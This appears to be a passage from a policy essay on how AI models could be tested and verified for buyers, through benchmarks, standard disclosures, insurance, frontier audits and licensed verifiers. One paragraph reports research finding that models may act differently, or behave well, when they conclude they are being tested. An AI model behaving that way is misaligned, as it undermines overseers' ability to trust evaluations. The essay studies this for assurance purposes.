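Tests are arriving faster than agreed methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark from the AI data company Scale meant to help federal agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST announced a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train on the answers. Both could give buyers a test to specify, but someone would still have to decide which score should stop a sale.

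NIST has also gone in the opposite direction. Its August draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits the shoe chain, whose main concern is refunds, better than a general benchmark would. But if two vendors each built their own test, a customer still couldn't compare their scores.

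The British findings raise another problem for testers, who may not know whether a model that concludes it is in a simulation would behave the same way elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. They found that the model's reasons for thinking so were often invalid, so it might reason the same way in real use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model might behave well when it suspects a test.

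### Standard disclosures

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes governing AI through insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' due diligence. All four need comparable information, so the paper's central proposal is that AI companies disclose the same facts in the same form. For adversarial testing, a company would report the scale and frequency of its tests, the risks they found and the outcomes.

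Their argument uses a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes risk. Suppose two refund agents would each save the shoe chain $500,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000 for the well-tested agent and $400,000 for the other. If λ is 0.5, the well-tested agent is worth $450,000 to the chain and the other $300,000. The chain would pay up to $150,000 more for the safer agent, but only if it could tell which agent was safer.

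Tomei and colleagues add that poor information changes λ itself, which they write as λ = λ₀ · e^(s·I). Here λ₀ is the buyer's normal dislike of risk, I is how much less the buyer knows than the seller, and s can be positive or negative. When I is 1, the riskier agent is worth about $170,000 to the chain if s is 0.5 and about $380,000 if s is −0.5. Uninformed buyers may therefore be too cautious or too relaxed, and the formula can't predict which without evidence about s. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on that evidence, since either mistake is costly.

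The strongest objection to the proposal also comes from the formula, because E(X) is the buyer's private return and, as the paper acknowledges, leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. Perfect disclosure would help the chain choose a refund agent, but damage to a hospital with no connection to the chain would still not affect its decision. The paper replies that markets should work alongside regulation and cannot protect society by themselves. That answer is fair, but it leaves the frontier case to regulators.

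Companies would also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Tomei and colleagues answer that drug companies disclose their trial methods and development milestones while patents protect their products. The comparison supports disclosing the number of tests and their results, but it is weaker for the attacks used in the tests, which are much less useful once developers have seen them. At least some of this information may soon have a common format. NIST published draft templates for public documentation of models and datasets, with comments due by 16 September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

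### Insurance priced on tests

Trout and colleagues want insurers to set prices from test results because claims data go out of date too quickly. The length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the oldest claims in a three-year record would involve agents that could handle tasks only 1/512 as long as today's agents can. Tests can be run on the current agent instead. The proposal also asks insurers to encourage or require regular tests after selling cover.

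Insurers would need to become much better at judging how well their clients manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is rough.

For frontier models, the main objection is that an insurer can lose only the money it has. If an insurer with $5 billion covers a developer that causes $1 trillion of damage, it goes bankrupt after paying 0.5% of the loss. Its premium and its interest in testing will therefore reflect the $5 billion it could lose, not the full damage. The paper's advice to exclude failures at the model's developer from coverage weakens the incentive to test further for now, because an insurer that follows it has no financial reason to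 examine the developer's model.

Trout and colleagues reply that extreme risks need separate institutions. They suggest a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (which pass extreme losses to investors), special liability rules and government backstops. The mutual is the most interesting of these for testing, because each developer would pay part of its rivals' losses, which gives it a reason to demand good tests from them. But the members might also agree to go easy on one another.

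Weil proposes making liability insurance compulsory for AI developers. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would hire the testers and decide what to test. This would give insurers leverage even over developers whose customers have none, and the policy could cover models used only inside the company. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk.

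Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the worst catastrophes. Part of Weil's answer is that the same precautions, such as containing models during tests, reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. Weil would also keep public oversight of extreme risks, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and have courts award punitive damages for near misses. The British incident might be an early test of that last idea, if anyone sued. But compulsory insurance needs a law, so the leverage would come from legislators rather than the market.

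### Independent frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine frontier developers as whole organisations, including their security, their safety decisions and their internal use of models. The auditors would see confidential material and choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company picked. Each finding would state the conditions under which it held and expire automatically when those conditions changed. That would meet the retest condition better than an annual certificate does.

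The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the auditor relies heavily on the company's information. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's claims. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now a buyer cannot get an audit that would reliably detect deliberate deception by a developer.

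The proposal itself does not require developers to agree to an audit. The paper acknowledges that if only careful companies volunteer, they pay the costs while the public remains exposed to risks from the others. Developers that volunteer would probably pay their auditors, and the paper cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

Brundage and colleagues propose several changes outside the audit. Governments would require frontier audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence, and would make frontier companies carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. A public-interest body would oversee the auditors, as one does for the auditors of American public companies. Brundage and colleagues also call for new payment models, but say these still need to be developed. Government purchasing is the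 most promising of these proposals because GSA already has the leverage and a standard clause. GSA could require an audit report in the same way that Microsoft requires a certificate.

Several people, including Brundage, Trout and Weil, contributed to both this paper and the insurance paper, so the agreement between the two papers is less independent than it looks.

### Licensed verifiers

Connecticut is piloting a licensing model in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and approves private organisations to check for them. According to AI Frontiers, Virginia is studying the idea, and a California bill that would have shielded verified developers from some lawsuits failed in 2026. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the Illinois legislature passed a bill that requires independent audits.

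In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have made large frontier developers hire licensed verifiers to audit them twice a year and report to the director of the federal testing centre. IAPP describes the verifiers as state-licensed, but DLA Piper's section-by-section analysis, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), says the director would license them.

The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July. According to BillTrack50, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow it. The very largest would also need licensed verifiers to judge whether the framework reduces catastrophic risks enough. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, an audit against a developer's own framework is easier to pass if the developer promises less. A verifier that judges the framework itself could object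 that the promises are too weak.

Weil sees a conflict of interest in letting developers choose and pay their verifiers, and also a problem with licensing the verifiers. Supporters want private verifiers because governments lack the expertise to judge frontier models, but a government would need much the same expertise to notice that a verifier was too lenient. If it had that expertise, it would have less need for verifiers.

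Brundage and colleagues partly answer this by describing financial auditing, where private firms do the audits and public authorities set the rules and punish negligence. Supervision can also take less work than testing everything, since a government body could repeat a sample of a verifier's tests, as researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, and withdraw the licence if the results differed widely. The British institute has shown that a public body can investigate a frontier model in depth, and the federal testing centre already publishes evaluations of Chinese models. This answer is convincing for repeatable tests but weaker for a verifier's opinion of a company's safety culture.

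LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still with the House committees in September. If Congress passed it, the largest developers would have to accept outside verification whether or not a customer or insurer asked for it.
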